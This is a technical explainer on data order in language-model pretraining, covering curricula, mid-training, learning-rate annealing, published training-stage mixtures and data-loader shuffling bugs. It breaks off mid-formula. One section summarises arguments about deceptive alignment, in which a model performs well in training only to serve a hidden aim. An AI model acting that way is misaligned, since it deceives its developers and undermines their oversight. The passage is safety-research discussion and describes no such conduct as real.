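# How shuffled frontier pretraining really is: data order, curricula and annealing stages

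## What it means for pretraining data to be shuffled

Pretraining is the long first part of training a large language model, in which the model works through a very large collection of text and learns to predict each next piece from the pieces before it. Developers shuffle the text beforehand, meaning they put it into a pseudo-random order. Most developers shuffle within a stretch of training, change the collection from one stretch to the next, and keep some kinds of text for the end. The common remark that language models learn from one shuffled pile of documents, while people and animals learn from experiences that follow one another in time, simplifies this.

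### How pretraining works

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that comes next in the text. A probability of 0.5 on the right token gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

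Training lowers the average loss a little at a time. The software takes a batch of text sequences and computes the gradient of the loss on it, meaning the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters the other way. One such move is a step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters before step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient on batch $t$, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (Most developers use an optimizer such as AdamW, which also rescales each gradient using earlier ones.) The gradient depends on the current parameters, and therefore on every earlier batch. If the gradient didn't depend on the parameters and the learning rate were constant, the steps would add up to the same total in any order.

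In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, in about 61,000 steps of roughly two million tokens each. Commercial models are far larger and train on trillions of tokens.

Large runs usually go through the bulk of their corpus once, though developers may repeat small, valuable sources. Liu and colleagues timed the entry of each specialised dataset so that it would not run out and repeat. Training an image classifier has traditionally meant many passes over the same pictures, reshuffled for each pass. Over fifty passes, every picture appears early, late and in between. In a single pass, each document contributes a gradient only once, at a point in the run set by its position in the data order.

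The corpus comes from several sources, such as web pages, books, code and mathematics. The data mixture is the share of each batch that comes from each source. One mixture in Liu and colleagues' code experiments was 20% code and 80% general web text.

Developers also vary the learning rate during the run, following a schedule. Most schedules start with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from zero or a low value to its peak, and Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, cite evidence that this makes training more stable. A decay follows. Under the widely used cosine schedule the rate after warmup is

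$$\eta_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_{\max}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak and $T$ the number of steps in the decay. The rate stands at half its peak midway, at about 15% three-quarters of the way through, and at about 2% with a tenth of the steps to go. A warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) instead holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. The cosine formula contains $T$, so the developer has to settle the length of the run in advance. With WSD the constant part can go on for as long as data and money last, and the developer can start the final decay from any checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

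The learning-rate schedule matters for data order because the same batch moves the parameters further when the learning rate is high. A document's position in training therefore determines both what the model has already learned when it sees the document and how large an update the document can cause.

### Four levels of order

The order of sequences within a batch does not matter, because the gradient is an average over them. Shuffling moves whole documents or long chunks of them, and the words inside keep their natural order, since next-token prediction would be pointless otherwise. Developers commonly pack several short, usually unrelated documents end to end to fill one training sequence.

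"Shuffled" normally describes the order of batches within a stage, a stretch of training during which the data mixture stays roughly fixed. A seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, determines a pseudo-random permutation of the documents, and the software follows it, so each batch is a small random sample of the whole stage. This is called "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.) sampling, though the term is slightly loose here because documents are not returned to the pool after use. LeDoux (2026) explains in *The Order Is The Message* that i.i.d. sampling is appealing because the gradient at each step is an unbiased estimate of the gradient on all the data, and the standard proofs about optimization hold.

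The data mixture changes between training stages. A developer may spend most of a run on broad web text and then switch to a mixture richer in mathematics and code. Shuffling the data within each stage doesn't remove this order. Similarly, if someone shuffles a pack of red cards and a pack of black cards separately and then puts one on top of the other, the colour of the last card is still predictable.

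The sharpest break comes between pretraining and post-training, the later training on instructions, preferences and rewards that turns the pretrained model, called the base model, into an assistant. Developers put post-training last by design. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes a pipeline that "strictly forces" a huge phase of next-token prediction and then a "disconnected" phase of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward.

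A claim that a model was trained on shuffled data therefore normally refers to the batches within a stage. The data could still be in any order at the two levels above.

### Curricula, mid-training and annealing

A curriculum is any deliberate ordering of training data. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to work from 1993 and 2009 in which the examples gradually became harder or more diverse, and note that the word now covers any strategic ordering. LeDoux instead uses "curriculum" for varying which examples the model trains on and when, and calls a rearrangement of one fixed set of examples an "ordering strategy". The distinction matters when comparing experiments, because a curriculum that drops or repeats examples changes the data as well as the order.

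Mid-training is, broadly, a shorter stage between the main pretraining run and post-training that uses a more curated data mixture but still trains the model to predict the next token. Developers use the term inconsistently. Tu and colleagues found that for Microsoft's phi-3.5, it meant a phase for adding multilingual and long-context data. They found that for Yi-Lightning, from the Chinese company 01.AI, it meant a transitional period of controlled shifts in the data, and for OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, a combination of curriculum, data mixing and a falling learning rate.

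Researchers also disagree on what separates mid-training from continued pretraining, which means further training of an existing model on specialised text. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two by whether general data stays in the mixture, and treat continued pretraining as the limiting case in which its share falls to zero. Tu and colleagues add that mid-training inherits the learning-rate dynamics of the main run. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, focuses mostly on who does the training and why. Wolfe describes mid-training as a planned stage in a model's original pipeline, while continued pretraining commonly starts from a finished model, often another organisation's, but concedes that the boundary is "somewhat blurry". Two developers who both report a gain from "mid-training" may therefore have done rather different things.

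"Annealing" has two meanings. The older one is lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, and an annealing stage is the period when this happens. Wolfe also uses "annealing the data mixture" to mean changing how often each source appears in the batches, usually to favour higher-quality or more specialised text. The two often happen together because many developers introduce their curated data just as the learning rate starts to fall. An improvement after such a stage could come from the new data, the lower learning rate or both, and finding out which requires an experiment that varies them separately.

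Two more terms apply to the end of a run. Replay means mixing earlier, general data into a later, specialised stage to guard against forgetting. A recency effect occurs when data from late in training influences the final model more than earlier data does. Any explanation of why gradient descent would produce one depends on the mathematics of the update rule.

### Learners whose experience comes in sequence

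Much of the interest in data order comes from comparing models with people. LeDoux calls human learning "profoundly non-IID". A child hears a sentence about an object, sees the object, then hears another sentence about it, and the order of these experiences carries information that none of them contains alone. According to LeDoux, neural network training deliberately destroys this structure. Shuffling came from classical statistics, where it makes proofs tractable, and researchers showed that it was sufficient for learning but not that it was the best choice. LeDoux proposes the loss of this order as the main candidate explanation for why models need about a thousand times more text than a child hears in its first ten years. However, the preprint's main experiment uses modular arithmetic, which is very different from a large language corpus.

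Wang et al. (2018), in *Ordering of training inputs for a neural network learner*, cited studies of people in which the order of similar and dissimilar examples affected learning, and said they knew of no systematic work on what happens when a neural network's batches are not random. *Learning to learn how to continuously teach humans and machines* (2023) contrasts image classifiers, which make repeated passes over shuffled datasets, with humans, who learn from a continuous stream of experience that does not repeat. Language-model pretraining falls between the two. It makes a single pass, so most of the text does not repeat, but the stream has no continuity from one document to the next.

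Dupoux and colleagues argue that AI has outsourced to human experts the control that children have over their own learning. Children "flexibly choose" what to attend to, what to learn and when to act or watch, whereas engineers choose a language model's data, objective and sequence of training recipes. They cite a finding that infants look longest at visual sequences of intermediate complexity, which in effect lets them set their own curriculum. They also compare critical periods, the windows in development when particular skills are easy to acquire, to a biological learning-rate schedule, and note that the brain replays recent experience during sleep.

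Others doubt how much of the gap between children and models comes from children choosing their own data. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen grants that a learner that picks its own data could in theory be efficient enough to explain the whole gap, but he observes that the data children actually pick does not look especially good. Dekker (2021) notes in *Training curricula and structured representations in human and machine learning* that other people often select our training experiences, as schools do. Shard theory, a perspective on how AI systems come to have values, emphasises what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime, as Daniel Filan explained when he interviewed Quintin Pope, one of its leading researchers, on the podcast AXRP (2023).

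This comparison combines several differences, and a better ordering of the corpus would change only the first, which is whether neighbouring experiences are related. Another is whether the learner chooses its experiences. In pretraining, the model's outputs don't affect which text comes next, though they do in the reinforcement learning of post-training. Models also stop learning at some point. Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025) observe in *What neuroscience can tell AI about learning in continuously changing environments* that developers usually train them once on a huge corpus and then deploy them with fixed parameters.

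### The argument over path dependence

A second reason to ask about order comes from AI safety. In a 2022 talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger discussed models that perform well in training only because doing so serves some other aim. During training, such a model behaves exactly like one that is really trying to do what its developers want. The two differ in disposition, meaning how they tend to behave when they could act in more than one way, such as honestly or deceptively. Hubinger argues that because the training data cannot distinguish them, the outcome depends on the inductive biases of training, its built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

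Hubinger describes two ways those biases might work. Under high path dependence, different training runs can produce very different models depending on the path each takes. He cites a study in which copies of the language model BERT, after further training on exactly the same data, sometimes generalised alike and sometimes quite differently. He adds that reinforcement learning can succeed on one run and fail on the next with an identical set-up. Under low path dependence, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. His first example is grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic fails to generalise for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. He also cites work suggesting that gradient descent finds a given solution about as often as one would by sampling random starting parameters and keeping those that perform well.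 Hubinger leaned "a little bit" towards low path dependence and allowed for a continuum between the two.

A follow-up post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of the training process. At maximum path dependence, circuits (the internal mechanisms that carry out parts of a task) that form early are never deleted, and a model's high-level properties stay roughly constant through the late phases of training. At the minimum, new circuits frequently replace old ones, and late training can change those properties drastically. If path dependence is high, a safety check halfway through training remains informative about the finished model and early interventions can last, but small differences between two laboratories' procedures could also produce models that behave differently. The post takes a "mostly agnostic"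 position on whether path dependence is high or low.

Its readers disagreed with one another. One offered to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures because results replicate so well. Another cited a paper's findings on "ossification", where pretraining leaves a model harder to adapt afterwards, as proof of high path dependence. A third doubted that one answer covers every training process, and added that low path dependence is especially hard to establish because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. *Speculation on path dependance in large language models*, a later forum post, likewise suggests that some aspects of a model probably depend heavily on the path and others much less.

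Path dependence covers the effects of the starting parameters, the optimizer settings and any early intervention, as well as data order. A model may also be sensitive to one kind of reordering but not another. Random shuffles all lack a trend, so a model could come out much the same under all of them and still differ if a developer moved all the code to the front. Repeated runs with new seeds test only random reordering.

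Both arguments therefore depend on whether developers really shuffle the data, and at which of the four levels, and on whether data order changes the resulting model. Order could affect the model's parameters, capabilities or dispositions. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) found that the parameters differed when two data sources swapped places. According to *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), order can preserve or degrade some capabilities. The safety argument depends on whether order affects dispositions.

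## What published training reports say about stages and late data

Technical reports on language models usually give the number of tokens in each training stage and describe where the text came from, so the data mixture is the level of order that outsiders can check most easily. In recent reports that break the data down by stage, developers train on broad text for most of the run and finish on a narrower selection. They disagree about how long the final part should be, how much general text should stay in it, and how large the learning rate should be by then.

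### Olmo 3 from start to finish

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes base models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and code along with the weights. The institute trained the models in stages, each defined by its data and learning-rate schedule. The 7B model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in mid-training and 50 billion in a long-context extension, or 97.5%, 1.6% and 0.8% of the total. The 32B model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in each of the later stages, which together made up 3.5% of its total.

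The first two stages differ sharply in what they contain. This table groups the team's own list of sources by kind:

| Kind of text | Pretraining | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.51T (76.1%) | 27.4B (27.4%) |
| Academic PDFs | 805B (13.6%) | 5.0B (5.0%) |
| Code | 409B (6.9%) | 20.0B (20.0%) |
| Mathematics (web pages and scientific papers, then synthetic problems and explanations) | 203B (3.4%) | 19.2B (19.2%) |
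| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5B (0.04%) | only as rewritten questions |
| Question-and-answer pairs | held back | 13.9B (13.9%) |
| Worked reasoning | held back | 8.3B (8.3%) |
| Instructions with responses | held back | 6.1B (6.1%) |

The source of the text changes along with its subject. The team describes the pretraining corpus as natural data, but datasets it labels synthetic make up 57.5% of mid-training. Much of the synthetic text came from other language models. For instance, the team used Qwen3 to rewrite mathematical web pages and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to produce worked reasoning.

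Olmo 3 began learning code and mathematics during pretraining. The 7B model trained on 409 billion tokens of code in pretraining and 20 billion in mid-training, so about 95% of the code in those two stages came in pretraining. Code did make up a larger share of each batch in mid-training. The team withheld what it calls task data (question-and-answer pairs, chat-style instructions and worked reasoning) until mid-training, which contains about 28 billion tokens of it, less than half a percent of everything the 7B model trained on.

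The team gives two reasons for holding task data back. First, the available pool is usually too small to make a difference at the scale of pretraining, even with synthetic text added. Spread evenly over the whole run, those 28 billion tokens would make up less than 0.5% of each batch, compared with 28% in mid-training. Second, task data tends to have an outsized effect on benchmark scores, which would make it hard to tell whether some other source was helping. Both reasons would hold even if late tokens had no more influence than early ones.

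The team does assume such an influence elsewhere. It focused its search for leaked benchmark questions on mid-training and the long-context stage, citing earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

A separate late stage also allows more time to choose the data. The team built the mid-training mixture while pretraining was still running, and tested candidates on earlier checkpoints. It considered 25 sources for mathematics alone, ran about 80 short trials on them and kept five. It then ran five rounds of full-length trials of complete 100-billion-token mixtures. If all the data had been shuffled together, the team would have had to finish this work before pretraining began.

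The team chose the pretraining mixture by training many 30-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens each, with a different mixture for each model. It then fitted a regression to predict benchmark results from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. Each small model's mixture stayed fixed throughout training, so the search could not show whether changing the mixture midway would help.

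The search also allowed repetition, up to roughly four to seven copies. The team had 137 billion tokens of code and used 409 billion, about three passes. It used its 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages about four and a half times, and it could repeat the best web documents up to seven times. The team defines one epoch as a single pass through a mixture that already contains these copies. Much of the code therefore appears at more than one point in the run.

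The long-context extension raised the model's context window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Its data combined long documents, some natural and some synthetically extended, with the mid-training data, so the task data appeared again in the last stage.

The team ran mid-training for the 32B model twice, with different seeds, and released a merge of the two resulting models because it scored better than either. The final weights therefore come from one long sequence of batches followed by two separate ones.

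### The same pattern at other developers

The approach builds on the institute's previous models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) attributes large gains on many benchmarks to a data mixture centred on mathematics, introduced during the annealing phase. The Olmo 3 team filtered leaked benchmark questions out of that mixture's 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics and reused the rest. They also added code, general knowledge, instructions and reasoning, which made the late stage a general preparation for post-training.

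Three reports from 2026 describe training recipes with the same outline but very different proportions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of the network for each token. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model from the Zhongguancun Academy and its partner institute, built for mathematics and web search. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Loopie, a pair of smaller mixture-of-experts models that apply each layer twice.

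| Model | Main pretraining | Later stages | Later stages' share of all tokens | What comes in late | General or earlier text in the later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 7B | 5.93T | 100B mid-training, 50B long-context | 2.5% | Task data; larger shares of code and mathematics | 32% web pages and PDFs in mid-training |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 23.8T | 850B, then 100B at longer context | 3.8% | Coding and science tasks with checkable answers, then long documents | 10%, then 35% |
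| *ZGCM-1* | 0.99T, then 3.20T | 180B, 240B and 181B at rising context lengths | 12.5% | Instructions, denser reasoning, records of agents using tools | 13%, falling to 9% |
| Gao and colleagues, Loopie | 2.28T (570B four times) | 1.26T | 36% | Code, mathematics, instruction-style and synthetic text | 2% natural web text, 18% rephrased web text |

The share of tokens in the later stages ranges from 2.5% to 36%, partly because the runs differ in total size. Beam's later stages contain 950 billion tokens, more than ZGCM-1's 600 billion, but Beam's main stage is more than five times as long as ZGCM-1's. Run size alone doesn't explain Loopie's share, because Loopie has both the shortest main stage of the four and the longest late stage.

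The recipes also differ in how new the late material is. Beam's pretraining mixture was already 35% code and 24% science, engineering and mathematics, and the first mid-training stage raised these shares to 45% and 30%. The form of the text changed more than its subjects. The Reflection team had other models turn research papers, code repositories and forum questions into self-contained problems, tutorials and terminal exercises, which were closer to the work that the model would do in post-training. A derivation from a paper, for example, became a task that supplies the context and withholds the result.

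Loopie's developers, by contrast, saved dedicated code and mathematics data for the second of two stages. The first stage consisted entirely of filtered web text, in four passes over one corpus of 570 billion tokens. The second included 262 billion tokens of dedicated code and 126 billion of dedicated mathematics. Because each web document appeared four times in the first stage, order in the narrow sense applies mainly between the two stages.

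ZGCM-1 is unusual in also ordering text within a stage. Over the first 0.99 trillion tokens, the team presented general-language documents from simpler to more complex vocabulary. It mixed in code and mathematics separately, because word difficulty was a poor guide to how hard a program or a proof is. It also removed the most complex documents, which were usually corrupted text. In a trial, this ordering had improved results on code and mathematics but made them slightly worse on general text. The second stage, of 3.20 trillion tokens, dropped the ordering, raised the shares of code and mathematics and added a specialised reasoning component. The team also excluded all first-stage documents from the second stage, so they appeared only in the first fifth of the run unless they were reused in mid-training.

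This is an explicit exception to shuffling all pretraining data together, but it covers about 21% of ZGCM-1's tokens and only the general-language part of those.

### How much earlier text comes back

The teams count different things as retained text, so the figures in the table's last column are not directly comparable. Beam's 10% is high-quality pretraining data that the Reflection team kept "for recall", to preserve the model's general knowledge and discourage overfitting. The 35% in the second stage combines data from pretraining and from the first mid-training stage. The team chose that figure after a grid search over mixtures. In its trials, long-context scores often rose while other benchmark scores fell by varying amounts, and the mixture's proportions strongly affected this trade-off.

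ZGCM-1's 13% and 9% cover only replayed pretraining data, which falls from about 23 billion tokens in the first mid-training stage to about 16 billion in the last. The last stage also replays shorter sequences. It extends the context length to 256,000 tokens, but 128 billion of its 181 billion tokens are in sequences of at most 16,000 tokens.

In Olmo 3, about 27% of the mid-training mixture comes from the best documents in the pretraining pool, and another 5% comes from a new crawl of scientific and educational sites. Loopie's 2% comes from newer web crawls, so it is general text but does not repeat Stage 1 data. General text therefore makes up between a fiftieth and a third of the late-stage mixture in the recipes that have one, depending on how it is defined.

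The teams give broadly similar reasons for replay. The Olmo team wanted to avoid moving too far from the pretraining distribution, the Gao team wanted to keep some exposure to natural web text, and ZGCM-1's developers wanted to maintain broad coverage as denser material came in. Even so, ZGCM-1's developers reduced replay stage by stage, and the Gao team used almost no natural web text in a stage of 1.26 trillion tokens. These recipes evidently did not fail outright, which suggests that forgetting is not severe or that general text is not the only remedy. Rephrased web text and general question-and-answer pairs may partly substitute for natural web text, and none of the figures isolates how much replay a model needs.

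### The learning rate where stages meet

The developers set the learning rate for their late stages in incompatible ways.

The Olmo team lowered the 7B model's learning rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak by the end of pretraining. Beam's rate fell to a thousandth of its peak. At the start of mid-training, the Reflection team reset the optimizer's memory of earlier gradients and warmed the learning rate up from zero to 5% of the pretraining peak, fifty times the rate at which pretraining had ended. The rate rose and fell this way in both mid-training stages, a pattern the team compares to a sawtooth. The team tried several values and chose 5% to balance learning the new material against forgetting the old. ZGCM-1 trained at a constant rate during general pretraining and at half that rate in mid-training.

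Gao and colleagues call Loopie's second stage "high-quality annealing", but in the terms used here only the data mixture anneals. They never lowered the learning rate from its peak, arguing that a falling schedule would weaken the influence of the good data they had saved for the end. The Reflection team lowered the rate so that late data would not overwrite too much. Both teams assume that the position of data matters, but they disagree about whether too much or too little influence from late data is the greater danger.

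DeepSeek's recent training runs are far larger and follow a warmup-stable-decay pattern. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training the Flash version on 32 trillion tokens and the larger Pro version on 33 trillion, with the learning rate constant for most of the run and then falling to a tenth near the end. Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), reports a much earlier decay. That model trained on 45 trillion tokens of multimodal data, with the rate constant up to 28 trillion, falling until 40 trillion, and low from there to the end. The 17 trillion tokens after the decay began make up more than a third of the total and are nearly three times as many as Olmo 3's entire training used.

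Batch size stayed fixed in that run, so the learning rate summed over the steps in each phase gives a crude measure of that phase's influence. The final 5 trillion tokens are 11% of the data but account for only about 1.4% of the summed learning rate. In Loopie, the last stage is 36% of the tokens and close to 36% of the sum. The measure is crude because a step at a low rate can still settle the parameters into a better place. Even so, the number of late tokens is a poor guide to their influence unless the schedule is also known. The schedule alone doesn't show whether the data mixture changed when the rate fell.

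DeepSeek also increased the batch size during V4's training, so early documents shared a step with fewer others. For most of training, each step of the Flash version covered 75.5 million tokens. When the learning rate began to fall, the team also cut the weight of an auxiliary loss, which trains the model to predict several tokens ahead, from 0.3 to 0.1.

### Changing the plan during a run

A stage plan that looks like a curriculum designed in advance can partly reflect decisions made during training. Olmo 3 may be an example. The first half of the 7B model's learning-rate curve follows a cosine over 5 trillion tokens, and the team stretched the second half so that the run would cover the full 5.93 trillion. This suggests that the target grew, although the team describes only the resulting schedule. The team planned the 32B run for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped it at 5.5 trillion, so the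 larger model missed about 7% of the mixture. Stopping a shuffled stage early leaves out only a random sample of its data, whereas stopping a stage sorted by subject or difficulty would leave out a particular kind of text.

The Reflection team has a formal procedure, called "tail-patching", for changing the mixture midway through a run. The team compiles the entire pretraining sequence before the first step, in the order the model will use it, so restarting the run cannot change the data. When valuable new data arrives during a run, the team keeps the part already consumed, lets unchanged sources continue their repeats, and rebuilds only the remainder under a new mixture. The model then receives the same data as if the change had been planned from the start. The report describes the method as standing practice but gives no example of a patched run.

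Changing the data mix during training makes the final model hard to describe with one set of percentages. Suppose a team raises the share of code from 20% to 40% halfway through. The average is 30%, so a table of totals would list the same share as for a run that kept code at 30% throughout. But the two models were trained on different proportions of code at each point in the learning rate schedule.

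Developers also adjust training in response to the model's performance. ZGCM-1's team evaluated checkpoints on knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code throughout training, and used the results to guide changes to the mixture, the curriculum and the timing of stages. It found that abilities improved at different times and that performance on mathematics and code fluctuated more in the short term. For some of Beam's mid-training data, the Reflection team measured how often the current checkpoint solved problems with computable answers, and selected those that were difficult but within the model's ability. If hardly any attempts succeeded, the team also checked whether the problem was ambiguous or damaged.

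The engineers thus chose the next dataset partly based on the model's performance. This is a little like infants' preference for sequences of intermediate complexity, except that the engineers choose for the model, a whole dataset at a time.

The training mixture can also change during post-training, and Reflection gives an unusually detailed record of this for Beam. The mixture of tasks changed five times during Beam's reinforcement learning. From 26% to 52% of the run, the model trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and from 52% to 65% only on software engineering. A harder set of software tasks was added at 83%. Software-engineering scores held steady during the science phase, and science and coding scores did not fall during the software phase. This mildly suggests that a long stretch on one subject need not erase another, at least when the model can already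 do both. However, this was a single run with no comparison, and each phase lasted about a quarter of the run or less.

### What outsiders can check

Even detailed reports give an incomplete account of data order. ZGCM-1's team complains that developers release most competitive models as open weights only, and that their filtering methods, mid-training curricula and long-context schedules remain "proprietary black boxes". In response, the team published its own per-stage data, intermediate checkpoints, code and training logs. The Allen Institute also publishes the data for Olmo 3, but describes the released mixtures as reconstructions of the data sampled during the actual runs.

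Reflection was partly open, publishing the size of each stage, the share of each category and the model's parameters. The corpus includes crawls from third-party providers, licensed textbooks and pages that Reflection processed with a proprietary parser, so nobody could rebuild it from the description. Reflection also holds a complete, checkable record of the order of Beam's pretraining data, which a study of data order would need.

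For some models, even the total number of pretraining tokens is missing. Gao and colleagues compare Loopie with several other models, listing 36 trillion tokens for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 25 trillion for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, and "Unknown" for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Without a total, an outsider cannot work out what fraction of the data came late, let alone what that data contained.

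This limits what can be said about the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The recipes above come from developers who release their models' weights, so using them to describe closed models is an extrapolation. It has some support, because developers working at very different scales, from ZGCM-1's 4.8 trillion tokens to Beam's 24.8 trillion, independently report a long general stage followed by an enriched one. Their reasons, such as scarce high-quality data and the need to prepare for post-training, would apply to a closed developer too. So it would be surprising if the closed developers kept one data mixture fixed throughout training.

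The open recipes are not fully independent, because they share data sources. Loopie takes the data for both of its stages from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets. ZGCM-1 takes its specialised reasoning data from the same family and part of its scientific text from the Allen Institute. Nemotron question-and-answer pairs make up 5% of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture. Code makes up about 20% of the late mixture in Olmo 3, ZGCM-1 and Loopie, which could mean that 20% works well or only that the teams read one another's reports. A closed developer with its own data and far more computing power might have chosen quite different shares. The open reports therefore give some idea of the general shape of closed training but very little of the share of each kind of data.

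### Why a recipe is weak evidence about order

Training reports describe how a developer trained a model, but they seldom show how the model would have turned out if the developer had used the same tokens in a different order.

Many things change at the boundary between stages. When Beam moved from pretraining to mid-training, the data mixture shifted towards tasks and the learning rate jumped. The team also reset the optimizer, doubled the sequence length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, changed how it packed documents into sequences and switched off several mechanisms that had kept the model's experts evenly loaded. An improvement from one checkpoint to the next could come from any of these changes, or from training on 850 billion more tokens.

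Comparisons between finished models are also hard to interpret. Loopie's larger model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and matched or beat Nemotron 3 Nano, which trained on 25 trillion from the same family of data, on most tests of knowledge and general ability. This does not prove that a carefully staged curriculum can replace a great deal of data, because the two models have different architectures and Loopie's total leaves out a further 2 trillion tokens of supervised training on instructions, mathematics, code and tool use. The Gao team runs that training at pretraining scale but counts it as post-training. Including it brings the total to about 5.5 trillion tokens, of which the web-only stage makes up 41%. The comparison therefore also depends on where pretraining ends and post-training begins, which is especially hard to decide in a pipeline like this one.

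Trials before the main run come closer to a proper test. The Olmo team, for example, mixed 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text, continued training from a checkpoint, and compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. This comparison shows whether a dataset is worth including late, but not whether it would have helped as much earlier, because both runs put their data at the end.

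Testing the effect of position alone would require two runs on the same tokens, one with the task data at the end and one with it spread throughout. At full scale, that takes a lot of computing time. Pretraining Beam took almost four weeks on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 processors, and a team with that much computing time to spare would usually rather train a better model than answer a scientific question.

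## Shuffling within a stage, and how much a different shuffle changes the model

The smallest change to the data order is to reshuffle a stage with a new seed. Researchers have repeated small pretraining runs with new seeds, and the differences between those runs provide a baseline for judging the effects of larger changes in order. If two curricula produce models that differ no more than two runs of the same curriculum, nobody can attribute the difference to the curricula. What a new seed changes depends on how the software shuffles.

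### From documents to batches

A pretraining corpus is too large for a computer's working memory, so developers keep it on disk in many files, called shards. Software joins the tokenised documents end to end and cuts the result into training sequences of equal length. Suppose sequences are 2,000 tokens long and the first three documents have 700, 1,500 and 3,000 tokens. The first sequence contains all of the first document and the first 1,300 tokens of the second. The next contains the remaining 200 tokens of the second and the first 1,800 tokens of the third.

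A program called the data loader then numbers the sequences and reads each once, in the order of the seeded permutation. A second run with the same data, code and seed therefore gets the same batches.

Developers can shuffle before or after cutting the text into sequences. GPT-NeoX, the code library behind the Pythia models, shuffles whole documents first and then packs them into sequences. A new seed gives each document new neighbours and moves the cuts, so the sequences themselves change. For this reason, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order" in *PolyPythias*. If a developer cuts first and then shuffles, every seed produces the same sequences in a different order, and documents that were adjacent on disk stay together.

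A loader may also keep the sources separate until it assembles a batch. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, uses a loader that samples each source separately in fixed proportions. The share of code, for example, therefore stays stable under any permutation, but the permutation still determines which code comes first.

### Small shuffle buffers

To read through a permutation, the loader has to jump to arbitrary sequences in the corpus. This is slow when the data streams in from remote storage, so some loaders use a shuffle buffer instead. The loader fills a buffer with the first items in the stream, outputs one at random, replaces it with the next item from the stream, and repeats.

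If a stream has six web documents followed by six code documents, and the shuffle buffer holds three, the first output must come from documents 1 to 3, the second from documents 1 to 4, and so on. The first code document, number 7, enters the buffer only after the fourth output, so the first four outputs are web documents whatever the seed. A full shuffle of the twelve would begin with four web documents only about 3% of the time.

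With a shuffle buffer of $B$ items, the item at position $i$ can't come out before position $i - B + 1$. The chance that it comes out more than $5B$ positions after $i$ is about $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%. If a corpus has a million documents, with all the web pages in the first half and all the code in the second, then even with a buffer of 10,000, the first 490,000 outputs are all web pages. The loader would log the data as shuffled, even though it shuffled only locally.

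A small buffer does no harm if each shard is already a random sample of the corpus, so developers often shuffle the whole corpus once before training. Van der Wal and colleagues released their data already tokenised and shuffled, with one version for each seed.

### Marin's faulty permutation

The Marin team discovered a less obvious fault near the end of training a 32-billion-parameter model. Storing a long random permutation takes memory, so the team's loader calculated each position when it needed it:

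$$p(x) = (a x + b) \bmod N$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $x$ is a place in the reading order, $p(x)$ is the item to read there, and "mod" means the remainder after division by $N$. If $a$ and $N$ have no common factor, every item appears exactly once. This method takes little computation and needs no stored table, but some choices of $a$ barely shuffle the data. With 1,000 items, $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, the loader reads items 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 999, then 2, 5, 8 up to 998, and finally 1, 4, 7 up to 997. It therefore goes through the corpus from front to back three times. If the first 500 items are web pages and the rest are code, each pass reads about 167 web pages in a row and then about 167 pieces of code.

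Marin's loader kept the proportions of the sources fixed, so the mixture could not drift like this, but the items within a source could. During the final stage, which ran from step 160,000 to 192,000 with a falling learning rate, the training loss jumped to a new level near step 190,000 and stayed there. The loss on held-out text did not change.

The team diagnosed the problem from the difference between the two losses. Training loss is measured on the current batches, so it changes when the text becomes easier or harder to predict, even if the model's ability stays the same. Held-out loss is measured on a fixed set of text, so damage to the model would have shown up there. The team had not changed the mixture, and it concluded that the permutation had begun to deliver a different kind of text. Severe loss spikes earlier in the run, at 70,000 to 80,000 steps, had another cause, and the team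 ended them by changing the design of the attention layers.

The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the stage with a Feistel permutation. This method splits the binary digits of an index into a left half $L$ and a right half $R$ and mixes them over several rounds:

$$L_{j+1} = R_j, \qquad R_{j+1} = L_j \oplus F(R_j, k_j)$$

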